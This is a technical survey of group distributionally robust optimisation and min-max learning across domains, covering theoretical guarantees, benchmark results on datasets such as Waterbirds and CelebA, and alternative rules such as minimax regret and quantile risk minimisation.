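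More data shrinks the slack but not the multiple of OPT. If the constant in the loss bound were 5, an optimum of 0.01 would give a guarantee of about 0.05, and an optimum of 0.2 would give about 1. Better algorithms cannot remove this limitation entirely, because standard hardness results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within an arbitrarily small s of OPT, even with a single group and normally distributed inputs. A single neuron is also far simpler than the networks people train with group DRO, for which no comparable guarantee is known.

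### Does group DRO inherit the guarantee for new domains?

Group DRO and min-max ERM share an objective, so Dwork, Hu and Shao's argument for Theorem 4.1 also applies to a model trained by group DRO, with one change. Suppose the groups are n domains drawn independently from P, and training returns a hypothesis ĥ in H whose largest empirical error is within ω of the smallest possible. The largest empirical error of ĥ can then exceed that of the universal hypothesis h* by up to ω, so the bound on the worst true error of ĥ rises from u + 2ε to u + 2ε + ω.

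Theorem 4.1 still applies if u is at most τ − α − 2ε − ω. With τ = 0.30, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, an optimisation error of ω = 0.03 lowers the largest error allowed for h* from 0.21 to 0.18.

The learner does not need to know ω, because the theorem covers any hypothesis in H that does well on every observed domain. If the worst empirical error after training is below τ − α − ε, which is 0.23 here, the guarantee holds whether or not training came close to the optimum.

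Gradient methods cannot minimise the error directly, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no predictions. They instead minimise a smoother surrogate, such as the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct label probability p. When the model predicts the wrong label, p is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69. The error on any domain is therefore at most the average loss on that domain divided by 0.69. For example, if the highest average loss on any domain is 0.25, the highest error is at most about 0.36.

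But the hypothesis with the smallest worst loss may be a poor choice for minimising the error. Mohri and colleagues describe two domains that contain the same single type of patient. All of these patients are ill in the first domain, and half are ill in the second. To minimise the worst cross-entropy, the model has to give illness a probability of 1/2, which leaves the diagnosis undecided. Always predicting illness gives an error of 0 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, the lowest possible error there. One could instead apply Theorem 4.1 to the loss itself, since the theorem's proof does not depend on binary labels, but τ, α and G would then all refer to the loss.

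The convergence rates apply to the average of the parameters over all training steps. For a linear model, this average is also a linear model, so it remains in H. Neural networks have no such guarantee for either the averaged or the final parameters, so the learner has to rely on measured errors. Methods that return a random choice among several hypotheses have the same problem as in multi-distribution learning, because the randomised predictor is generally not in H.

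Capping the group weights also changes the guarantee for new domains. If the five largest errors among 100 domains average 0.2, one of them could be as high as 1, but at most three can exceed 0.3, because four errors above 0.3 would push the average above 0.24. The extension of Theorem 4.1 by Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, which allows failures on a fraction φ of the observed domains, therefore applies with φ = 0.03. A learner that minimises the average of the worst few errors can still get a guarantee for new domains, but its bound on the bad-domain rate never falls below 3% unless fewer than three of the measured errors exceed 0.3.

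The largest gap is that groups are often fixed categories rather than draws from P. In one data set that Sagawa and colleagues built, the four groups are the combinations of waterbirds or landbirds with a water or land background. These are the only combinations, so there is no meta-distribution from which to draw a fifth. A low worst-group error therefore supports a claim about new mixtures of the four groups, but not about photographs with another kind of background.

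Treating the four groups as random draws anyway would give almost no information. Even with only two hypotheses whose errors are known exactly, the finite-class bound on the bad-domain rate at δ = 0.05 is ln(40)/4, or 0.92. Reaching 5% would take 74 groups, and far more for a class as rich as a neural network. A hospital network could meet the sampling condition by recruiting hospitals at random and treating each as a group. If it instead pooled their records and grouped patients by age and sex, it would lose the guarantee for new hospitals, however many it had recruited.

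## What happens when group DRO is used to train neural networks?

The convergence proofs for group DRO assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method works on them. Most studies train a network on several groups and test it on new examples from the same groups. A few test it on whole domains left out of training, which is harder. If the groups were hospitals, the usual test would use new patients from the training hospitals, and the harder test would use patients from a hospital that supplied no training records.

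Studies of known groups usually report worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the largest group error. A worst-group accuracy of 41% means that the network is wrong on 59% of the examples in its worst group.

### Networks that memorise their training data

In the standard experiments, from 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on three data sets. Each contains a cue that usually goes with the correct label but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, which they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain a word such as "never". Each combination of label and cue is a group.

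| Data set | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | Size of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | Blond men | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | Second sentence follows and contains a negation | 1,521 |

Sagawa and colleagues took two widely used pre-trained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further on these data sets. They used the usual settings and trained until the networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly. Accuracy on new examples, in per cent, was as follows.

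| Data set | Average, pooled ERM | Worst group, pooled ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Each of these networks had a worst-group training accuracy of at least 99%. Group DRO had worked as intended on the training data, but it made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI.

The guarantee for min-max ERM requires each group's empirical error to be close to its true error. On CelebA, the largest empirical error for any group was zero and the largest true error was 0.59, so the estimate accuracy ε was at least 0.59. The guarantee of coming within 2ε of the best hypothesis is then uninformative, because 2ε exceeds 1, the largest possible error. Also, once the loss is near zero on every training example, it is near zero in every group, so a network that minimises the average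 loss also minimises the largest group loss.

On CelebA, the small size of the groups explains little of the gap between estimated and true error. For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error estimate from 1,387 blond men within 0.04 of the truth with 95% probability. The estimate was off by 0.59 because training searched through networks flexible enough to memorise all 1,387 portraits. On Waterbirds, sample size does matter, because with only 56 photographs the same bound is 0.18.

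Waterbirds is a partial exception to this failure. Group DRO reached 76.9% there, compared with 60.0% for the other method, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the two methods presumably produce different ones.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

The remedy is to stop the network from memorising, which Sagawa and colleagues tried in two ways. The first was a much stronger ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large weights. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

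| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM, full training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Pooled ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Pooled ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When a network cannot fit every training example, fitting one group better means fitting another worse, and the training objective determines the balance. Pooled ERM fits small groups poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. On Waterbirds with early stopping, it correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 74.2% for group DRO.

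The size of group DRO's gain depends heavily on the baseline. Against pooled ERM with the same early stopping, group DRO gains 79 points on Waterbirds, 63 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Fully trained pooled ERM is a fairer baseline, because nobody who cared about the worst group would stop pooled ERM that early. Against that baseline, the gains are 26, 47 and 12 points.

Sagawa and colleagues also chose each method's penalty and stopping time to maximise worst-group accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. Group DRO then reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for pooled ERM. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than pooled ERM's.

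### An allowance for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy varied greatly between groups. On Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Training loss therefore underestimates true loss more for small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by minimising

max over groups g of [ average training loss on g + C/√n_g ],

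where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant. The square root imitates the way error bounds shrink with sample size. No theory supplies C, so they choose it by validation.

On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which gives an allowance of 0.27 for the smallest group (56 examples) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 examples). The smallest group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.23 below that of the largest.

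Under the strong penalty, the allowance raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4 the correction was too strong, improving performance on the smaller groups but worsening it on the larger ones.

Subtracting εᵢ from each hospital's estimate, as proposed earlier, has the opposite effect. The allowance makes sense here because overfitting is the larger danger when the network can memorise a small group.

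### Does simple rebalancing do as well?

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. A much simpler approach is to give every group equal influence from the start. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways to do this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from each group equally often.

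They added a fourth data set, CivilComments, in which the network must recognise toxic online comments and the misleading cue is a mention of a demographic group. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
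|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Pooled ERM has the most surprising results. It scores 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the 2019 experiments, and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%. Group DRO's lead over pooled ERM shrinks from 28 points to under 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage in the 2019 figures therefore disappears with a more thorough search over pooled ERM's settings.

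Subsampling does well given how little data it uses. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795. It averages 82.2% over the three data sets other than MultiNLI, compared with 81.3% for group DRO. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

MultiNLI is the only data set where group DRO beat both rebalancing methods by more than chance variation. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation, which is the misleading cue, so the network can't use the cue on most of the data and has to learn the real task anyway. Subsampling still discards more than 95% of the examples to remove that cue. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data, or the early stopping that reweighting needs, cancels the benefit of rebalancing.

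Equal weights can also be wrong because the groups are not equally hard. Sagawa and colleagues tried reweighting on MultiNLI too. It reached only 64.8%, less than pooled ERM, because it overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO sets the weights by loss, so it prioritises a rare group only while the network is doing badly on it.

### Where the group labels matter most

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels are more valuable in the validation set than in the training set. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 15.6 for pooled ERM and 10.4 for subsampling. Each drop is larger than the 7-point difference between pooled ERM and group DRO when both use group labels for validation.

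The theory explains this. Choosing the network with the best worst-group validation accuracy is, in effect, min-max ERM over a small set of trained networks. Because the set is small and none of the networks trained on the validation examples, the measured group errors are informative again.

Group DRO and reweighting also depend on regularisation. When the search was restricted to weak penalties and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points and reweighting lost 12, but subsampling lost only 1.5. A linear classifier shows why. If a line can separate the two classes and training runs for long enough, logistic regression converges to the line with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Changing the weights therefore doesn't move the line, though removing examples can.

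LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) later found the same weakness in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, where they balanced only the class labels, such as blond and not blond, without using groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, repeating or upweighting examples of the rarer class raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but it later collapsed to about the level without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples, which were repeated many times during training.

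Discarding data can lower worst-group accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds. Cutting the number of landbirds by a factor of 3.3 also shrank the already small group of landbirds over water, from 184 images to about 56.

A less demanding way to use group labels is to train the network by pooled ERM and then retrain only its last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. Some studies had found that this helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which was hard to explain. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested one explanation based on how the network's internal features cluster during training, and their experiments did not support it. Retraining the last layer gave large gains over pooled ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but no improvement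 when the balance was the same. So pooled ERM often learns the features needed to classify the worst group, but its last layer relies too heavily on the misleading cue.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use group DRO as a baseline, but often without running it. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, the same figures as in 2019. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers. A new method that beats 91.4% on Waterbirds may be better than group DRO, or it may have had a better hyperparameter search. Pooled ERM gained 22 points on Waterbirds between 2019 and 2021 with no change to its objective.

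Group DRO is also competitive on tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that group DRO had an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8% across five benchmarks. The paper's own method reached 73.7% with true group labels and 72.6% with estimated ones.

Results are much less stable when the groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cut four image data sets to 1,000 images each, leaving a minority group with eight training images and two validation images. They made two versions of each data set and also used a small medical data set in full. They trained a network by pooled ERM, then applied group DRO to it.

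Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, by 1 to 49 percentage points. On one version of a tissue-image data set, where the colour cast of the images was the misleading cue, it rose from 9.2% to 53.9%. In the ninth case, a version of a smile-recognition task, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

When Delzer and Bender repeated the smile task with group labels from an automatic tool, worst-group accuracy was 40.8%. The labels are unlikely to have helped, because they were poor. Only a fifth of the images the tool assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. The more plausible explanation, which Delzer and Bender also give, is that two validation images are too few to choose a network by. Measured accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a network that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right.

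The method that did best overall in the study adds altered images to the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than group DRO's in six of the nine cases, lower in two and equal in one. But it requires a teacher who can tell whether an alteration has changed the correct label, so it uses information that group DRO doesn't have.

### When a known group changes

In all these tests, a group's test examples come from the same source as its training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses different sources for the smallest group. In its version of CelebA, no blond man in the training data wears glasses, but every blond man in the test data does.

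Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% when the blond men in the test data wore glasses. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men make up only about 1% of the data. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover this change because no mixture of the training groups contains blond men with glasses. Jo and colleagues' method also protects against changes in the network's internal representation of each example. This extra protection made the drop smaller, but worst-group accuracy still fell from 90.4% to 72.1%.

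Jo and colleagues first trained group DRO on a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training images and all seabirds in the test images. Surprisingly, it scored higher with this shift (91.7%) than on the standard data (90.6%), because the standard data set labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data. The shift had therefore lowered its score by 2.4 points. The wrong labels had lowered its standard score by 3.5 points, which is more than the difference between many of the competing methods on this data set.

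### Language and speech

In tests of neural networks on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO beats rebalancing by a wide margin on one and not at all on the other. *STaR-DRO* (2026) shows that a lower loss does not always mean better predictions. It studies a task in which a model assigns codes and sub-codes. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, standard DRO lowered the average group loss but also lowered the F1 score, which combines the rates of false and missed labels, by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A version of DRO with steadier weights raised both scores by 1.1 points.

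Steadier weights also helped in speech recognition. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 8,100 hours of untranscribed speech in five languages. A randomly generated codebook converts each short stretch of sound into one of 1,024 codes, and the network learns to predict the codes for hidden parts of the recording. Some codebooks produce harder prediction tasks than others, so Khan and colleagues used four codebooks and treated each as a group.

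With L_g as the loss on codebook g and z_g as its weight, the training objective is

min over networks of max over weights z of [ Σ z_g L_g − λ · KL(z, uniform) ].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the weights are from equal, and λ sets the penalty for unequal weights. For a given network, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g/λ). With λ = 0, all the weight goes to the codebook with the largest loss, as in pure min-max training. In one training step without the penalty, the losses on the four codebooks were between 3.29 and 3.35, and the codebook with a loss of 3.35 had all the weight. In a step with the penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 0.23 and 0.28.

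Khan and colleagues then trained the network further on transcribed speech in each language and measured the word error rate, for which lower is better.

| Weights on the codebooks | Average over five languages (%) | Portuguese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| λ = 0 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| λ = 1 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| λ = 1.5 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

Pure worst-case training was slightly worse than equal weights, and a mild preference for the harder codebooks was better than either. The 8.4% figure is slightly optimistic because it is the best of several settings on the test data, but all three positive values of λ beat equal weights. The groups here are prediction tasks, and every recording belongs to all four. The gain for Portuguese, which had by far the least training data, is therefore welcome, but the objective did not target it. The experiment tests how to combine training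 tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about how to serve underrepresented speakers.

The penalty adds another setting to tune, usually by training a separate network for each candidate value. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) instead adjust a similar penalty during training to minimise the worst group loss on validation data. They report better worst-group predictions in tests that change the minority groups themselves, as the tests of Jo and colleagues do.

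### Domains held out of training

The main benchmarks for testing on held-out domains are DomainBed and WILDS, both from around 2020. They differ greatly in how many domains they contain. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 lower bound on the number of training domains was described earlier, list the counts.

| Collection | Data set | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | ColoredMNIST | 3 |
| DomainBed | VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita | 4 each |
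| DomainBed | RotatedMNIST and DomainNet | 6 each |
| WILDS | Camelyon17 | 5 |
| WILDS | CivilComments | 16 |
| WILDS | GlobalWheat | 47 |
| WILDS | RxRx1 | 51 |
| WILDS | FMoW | 80 |
| WILDS | iWildCam | 323 |
| WILDS | OGB-MolPCBA | 120,084 |

The 16 domains in CivilComments are combinations of a demographic group and a label, and they all appear in the training data, so it is not really a held-out test. Group DRO's worst-group score of about 70% on it is a result for known groups.

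The DomainBed study compared many methods designed to perform well on new domains and found that carefully tuned pooled ERM did as well as the best of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of domains. Each data set has at most six, and at least one of those is held out, so no method has much chance to learn how domains vary.

The argument is convincing for ColoredMNIST. A quarter of its labels are wrong, so a digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The largest training-domain error is 20% for a rule that follows colour and 25% for one that follows shape. Min-max ERM therefore selects the colour rule, as pooled ERM does, and misclassifies about 90% of the test images. Nothing in the two training domains suggests that colour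 could mislead. According to Wang and colleagues, the best known method did no better than guessing.

The shortage of domains cannot explain everything in WILDS. By the finite-class formula, iWildCam's 323 domains would be enough to bound the bad-domain rate at 5%, with 95% confidence, for any of about 500,000 hypotheses that passed on all of them, if their errors were known exactly. A neural network can represent far more hypotheses than that, but 500,000 is plenty for comparing networks that have already been trained. With Camelyon17's five domains, the bound for even a single hypothesis is 45%. A disappointing result on iWildCam therefore needs a different explanation from one on Camelyon17.

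Wang and colleagues' experiment with up to 192 training domains, described earlier, also included group DRO. In each training domain, the probability that colour agreed with the label was a random number between 0 and 1. Group DRO's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of pooled ERM's at every number of domains tested from 4 to 192. It was 67.1% with four domains, 72.9% with 12 and 74.4% with 192.

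This result supports the claim that more domains help, but each domain came with about 7,000 images, so the networks with more domains also had more data. The result does not show that pooled ERM is at least as good as group DRO when there are many domains. Colour agrees with the label half of the time on average, so pooling many domains makes colour useless for predicting the label and leaves no spurious correlation for pooled ERM to learn.

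Suppose a network recognises the digits perfectly and its training domains are equally large. Pooled ERM then selects colour over shape only if colour's average agreement with the label is above 75% or below 25%. The probability of this is 8% with four domains and about 0.2% with 12. Min-max ERM selects colour only if the agreement is above 75% in every domain or below 25% in every domain, which has a probability of 0.8% with four domains. Both rules nearly always select shape, and the experiment with four domains was too noisy to show the small difference between them.

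Pooled ERM and min-max ERM would make different predictions if a few domains differed sharply from the rest. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in nine tenths of the domains and 10% of the time in the others. The average agreement is 82%, so with many training domains pooled ERM uses colour and misclassifies about 90% of the images in the rarer domains. Min-max ERM uses shape once its sample includes one of the rarer domains, which has a probability of 96% with 30 domains. But a benchmark with a single held-out domain would probably not reveal this, because nine times out of ten that domain would be a common one, where colour gives 90% accuracy and shape gives 75%, and pooled ERM would score higher.

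## When is the largest error the wrong quantity to minimise?

Even the best predictor is sometimes wrong, because two patients can have identical records but different diseases, and a hospital can record its diagnoses carelessly. If the amount of this unavoidable error differs between domains, the largest error may mostly measure noise.

Suppose no predictor can have an error below 0.40 on domain 1 or below 0.05 on domain 2, and H contains three hypotheses.

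| Hypothesis | Error on domain 1 | Error on domain 2 | Excess over the best, domain 1 | Excess over the best, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| g | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| k | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

Min-max ERM selects f because its largest error, 0.40, is the smallest of the three. Compared with g, f makes two fewer wrong diagnoses per hundred patients in domain 1 and 28 more per hundred in domain 2.

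Min-max ERM can also go wrong when one hypothesis is the best choice on every domain. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies domains that share a true rule c but have wrong labels at different rates. If a domain's noise rate is η, a hypothesis that disagrees with c on a fraction q of its patients has error η + (1 − 2η)q there. Suppose the noise rates are 0.40 on domain 1 and 0.05 on domain 2, so that c has errors of 0.40 and 0.05. A hypothesis that matches c on domain 1 but disagrees with it on 38% of patients on domain 2 has errors of 0.40 and 0.39. Both hypotheses have a largest error of 0.40, so min-max ERM could select either, whereas pooled ERM would select c because its average error is lower.

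Garg and colleagues' method removes the noise before learning the final predictor. It trains a separate classifier on each domain, uses it to relabel one held-out example from that domain, and then learns a single predictor from the relabelled examples. This works only if each domain has enough data to train an accurate classifier.

### Subtracting the best achievable error

The last two columns of the table suggest a different rule. The regret of h on D is its error minus the smallest error that any hypothesis in H has there:

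regret(h, D) = err(h, D) − min over h′ in H of err(h′, D).

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose choosing the hypothesis whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is g, whose largest regret is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for k and 0.30 for f.

Their example uses squared loss. A quantity always equals 0.1 on the first domain, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability on the second. The learner must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of the average on both domains. The estimate 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on the first domain and 0.29 on the second, while 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, although any estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 on the second domain. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, whose loss is 0.03 higher than that of 0.6 on the noisy second domain but 0.21 lower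 on the first.

Another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples shows that regret can also mislead. The version below uses a difference of 0.01 between Y and Z on domain 1.

| Hypothesis | Error on domain 1 | Error on domain 2 | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects Y, although Z is almost as good on domain 1 and far better on domain 2. This happens because X has a perfect score on domain 1, which gives both Y and Z a large regret there. Without X, the largest regrets would be 0.50 for Y and 0.01 for Z, so the rule would select Z. A hypothesis that nobody would use can therefore change the choice between two others. Min-max ERM does not have this problem, because the largest error of a hypothesis does not depend on the other hypotheses in H.

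A learner also has to estimate the best error on each domain. If every error estimate is within ε of the truth, each estimated regret can be off by 2ε, so the selected hypothesis can have a largest regret up to 4ε above the smallest possible. The corresponding gap for min-max ERM is up to 2ε. The problem is worse when H can fit the sample from each domain perfectly, as with neural networks that memorise their training data. Every estimated best error is then zero, so minimising the largest estimated regret is the same as min-max ERM.

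With smoother losses, regret can be easier to estimate than loss, because the two predictors being compared face the same noisy labels and much of the noise cancels in the difference. When the smallest group in a data set has m examples and the loss is bounded, Agarwal and Zhang's method comes within order 1/√m of the smallest possible worst regret. For squared loss and a convex class, this gap shrinks to order 1/m if some predictor has almost no regret on any group. They prove that minimising the worst loss cannot in general achieve the faster rate, even with two distributions.

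Their algorithm is the usual two-player game, except that each distribution's weight grows with its regret instead of its loss. A second version of it divides each regret by a number that is larger for distributions further from the training data. If the same predictor is best everywhere, the error bound for each distribution then depends on how well the data cover that distribution rather than the worst-covered one.

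Agarwal and Zhang consider only reweightings of the training distribution, but low regret can also carry over to unseen domains. The proof of Theorem 4.1 needs only that each hypothesis has an error on each domain, so regret can replace error. The theorem then requires some hypothesis to have regret at most τ − α − 4ε on essentially every domain, where τ is now the largest acceptable regret. The O(d log(1/α)) bound on the shattering dimension still holds, because subtracting the same number from every hypothesis's error on a domain does not change the differences between those errors.

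A threshold on regret helps when noise varies between domains. An error threshold must be at least 0.40 for at least one hypothesis in the first table to pass domain 1, and f then passes domain 2 with an error of 0.35. A regret threshold of 0.03 admits only g. But a new clinic with a guarantee of low regret still does not know how often the tool will be wrong, because the clinic does not know its own unavoidable error.

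### Improving on no prediction at all

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced a related rule for linear regression in 2015, under the name maximin effects. It compares each predictor with the prediction zero instead of with the best predictor. For a single input x and a slope b, the explained variance on a domain is

E[y²] − E[(y − bx)²],

and the rule chooses the b whose smallest explained variance across domains is largest. The noise in y adds the same amount to both terms and cancels.

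Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1 on two domains. The true slope is 1 on the first, with noise variance 1, and 3 on the second, with noise variance 9. Each of the three rules then gives a different answer.

| Rule | Slope | Squared errors | Explained variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst error | 3 | 5 and 9 | −3 and 9 |
| Smallest worst regret | 2 | 2 and 10 | 0 and 8 |
| Largest worst explained variance | 1 | 1 and 13 | 1 and 5 |

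The worst-error rule fits the noisy domain exactly but does worse on the other domain than predicting zero. The maximin slope never does worse than predicting zero on any observed domain, because a slope of zero is always available and explains none of the variance. The baseline, which is the error of predicting zero, is also much easier to estimate than the best error on each domain, because it does not require a search over H.

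This rule can be too cautious. When the inputs have the same distribution in every domain, it selects the weighted average of the domains' slopes that is closest to zero. If the slopes are 1 and −1, it selects 0, so its predictions ignore the input. This is reasonable if the next domain could have either slope, but it ignores an effect that is strong in both domains. The rule also depends on zero being a sensible default, which is less obvious for a diagnosis than for an investment return.

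### Disregarding the few worst domains

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that worst-case training is too conservative because the worst domain is unlikely to occur. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) repeats the criticism. Eastwood and colleagues instead solve

minimise t over h and t, subject to Pr[err(h, D) ≤ t] ≥ q, where D is a new draw from P.

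With q = 0.9, the rule selects the hypothesis with the lowest 90th-percentile error across domains. Setting q = 1 minimises the worst-case error over P, and setting q = 0.5 minimises the median error.

The bad-domain rate and the error quantile both summarise the distribution of errors across domains. Dwork and colleagues fix the acceptable error τ and bound the share of domains above it, whereas Eastwood and colleagues fix the share and minimise the error. A hypothesis has a bad-domain rate of at most 10% at τ = 0.3 exactly when its 90% quantile is at most 0.3. A hospital regulator with a firm accuracy standard would presumably start from τ, while a developer who does not know what accuracy is achievable may find it easier to start from q.

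Quantiles help with unequal noise only if the noisy domains are rare. Suppose 5% of the domains in P are like domain 1 in the first table and the rest are like domain 2. At q = 0.95, the quantile is 0.35 for f, 0.07 for g and 0.05 for k, so the rule does not select f. If 20% are like domain 1, the quantiles are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.50, so the rule selects f, as min-max ERM does.

The guarantee for the quantile rule also requires more domains. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one for all hypotheses at once as the numbers of domains and examples per domain grow. Even for one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 domains to estimate the share with acceptable errors to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the hypothesis has acceptable errors in every sampled domain, 59 domains are enough to show, with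 the same confidence, that its errors are unacceptable in at most 5% of domains. The quantile rule is useful when no hypothesis has acceptable errors in every domain, which is also why Dwork and colleagues relax their benchmark.

With few domains, the estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed errors into a curve whose tail extends beyond the largest of them. In the version that fits a normal distribution, the quantity to minimise is

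mean error + z(q) · standard deviation of the errors,

where z(q) is about 1.28 for q = 0.9 and 2.33 for q = 0.99. This can reward a hypothesis for being worse. A hypothesis with errors of 0.30 and 0.30 on two domains scores 0.30, but one with errors of 0.30 and 0.10 scores 0.53 at q = 0.99, although it is at least as good on both.

Eastwood and colleagues justify rewarding equal errors with a proof for a linear model in which some inputs cause the outcome and others are only correlated with it. They show that, as q approaches 1, the method recovers the true causal coefficients under suitable conditions, one of which is that the causal predictor has the same error on every domain. This condition fails when the amount of noise differs between domains.

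A quantile also doesn't reflect how large the errors are on the excluded domains. At q = 0.9, a hypothesis can be wrong about every patient on 9% of domains without affecting its score. Minimising the average error over the worst 10% of domains would count those errors, but it would bring back some of the sensitivity to noise.

### Returning more than one answer

The rules so far all assume that the predictor must commit to one label. Tsibulsky and colleagues drop this requirement, because when the same symptoms indicate different diseases in different places, no single answer is good everywhere. Their predictors return a set of labels, and the loss on a domain is

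max over labels y of Pr[y is not in the set, given that y is the true label].

If the loss is below 0.1, the predictor misses fewer than 10% of the patients with each condition. A predictor that returns every label has zero loss but is useless, so the goal is to keep the loss below a chosen level on as many domains as possible while returning small sets of labels.

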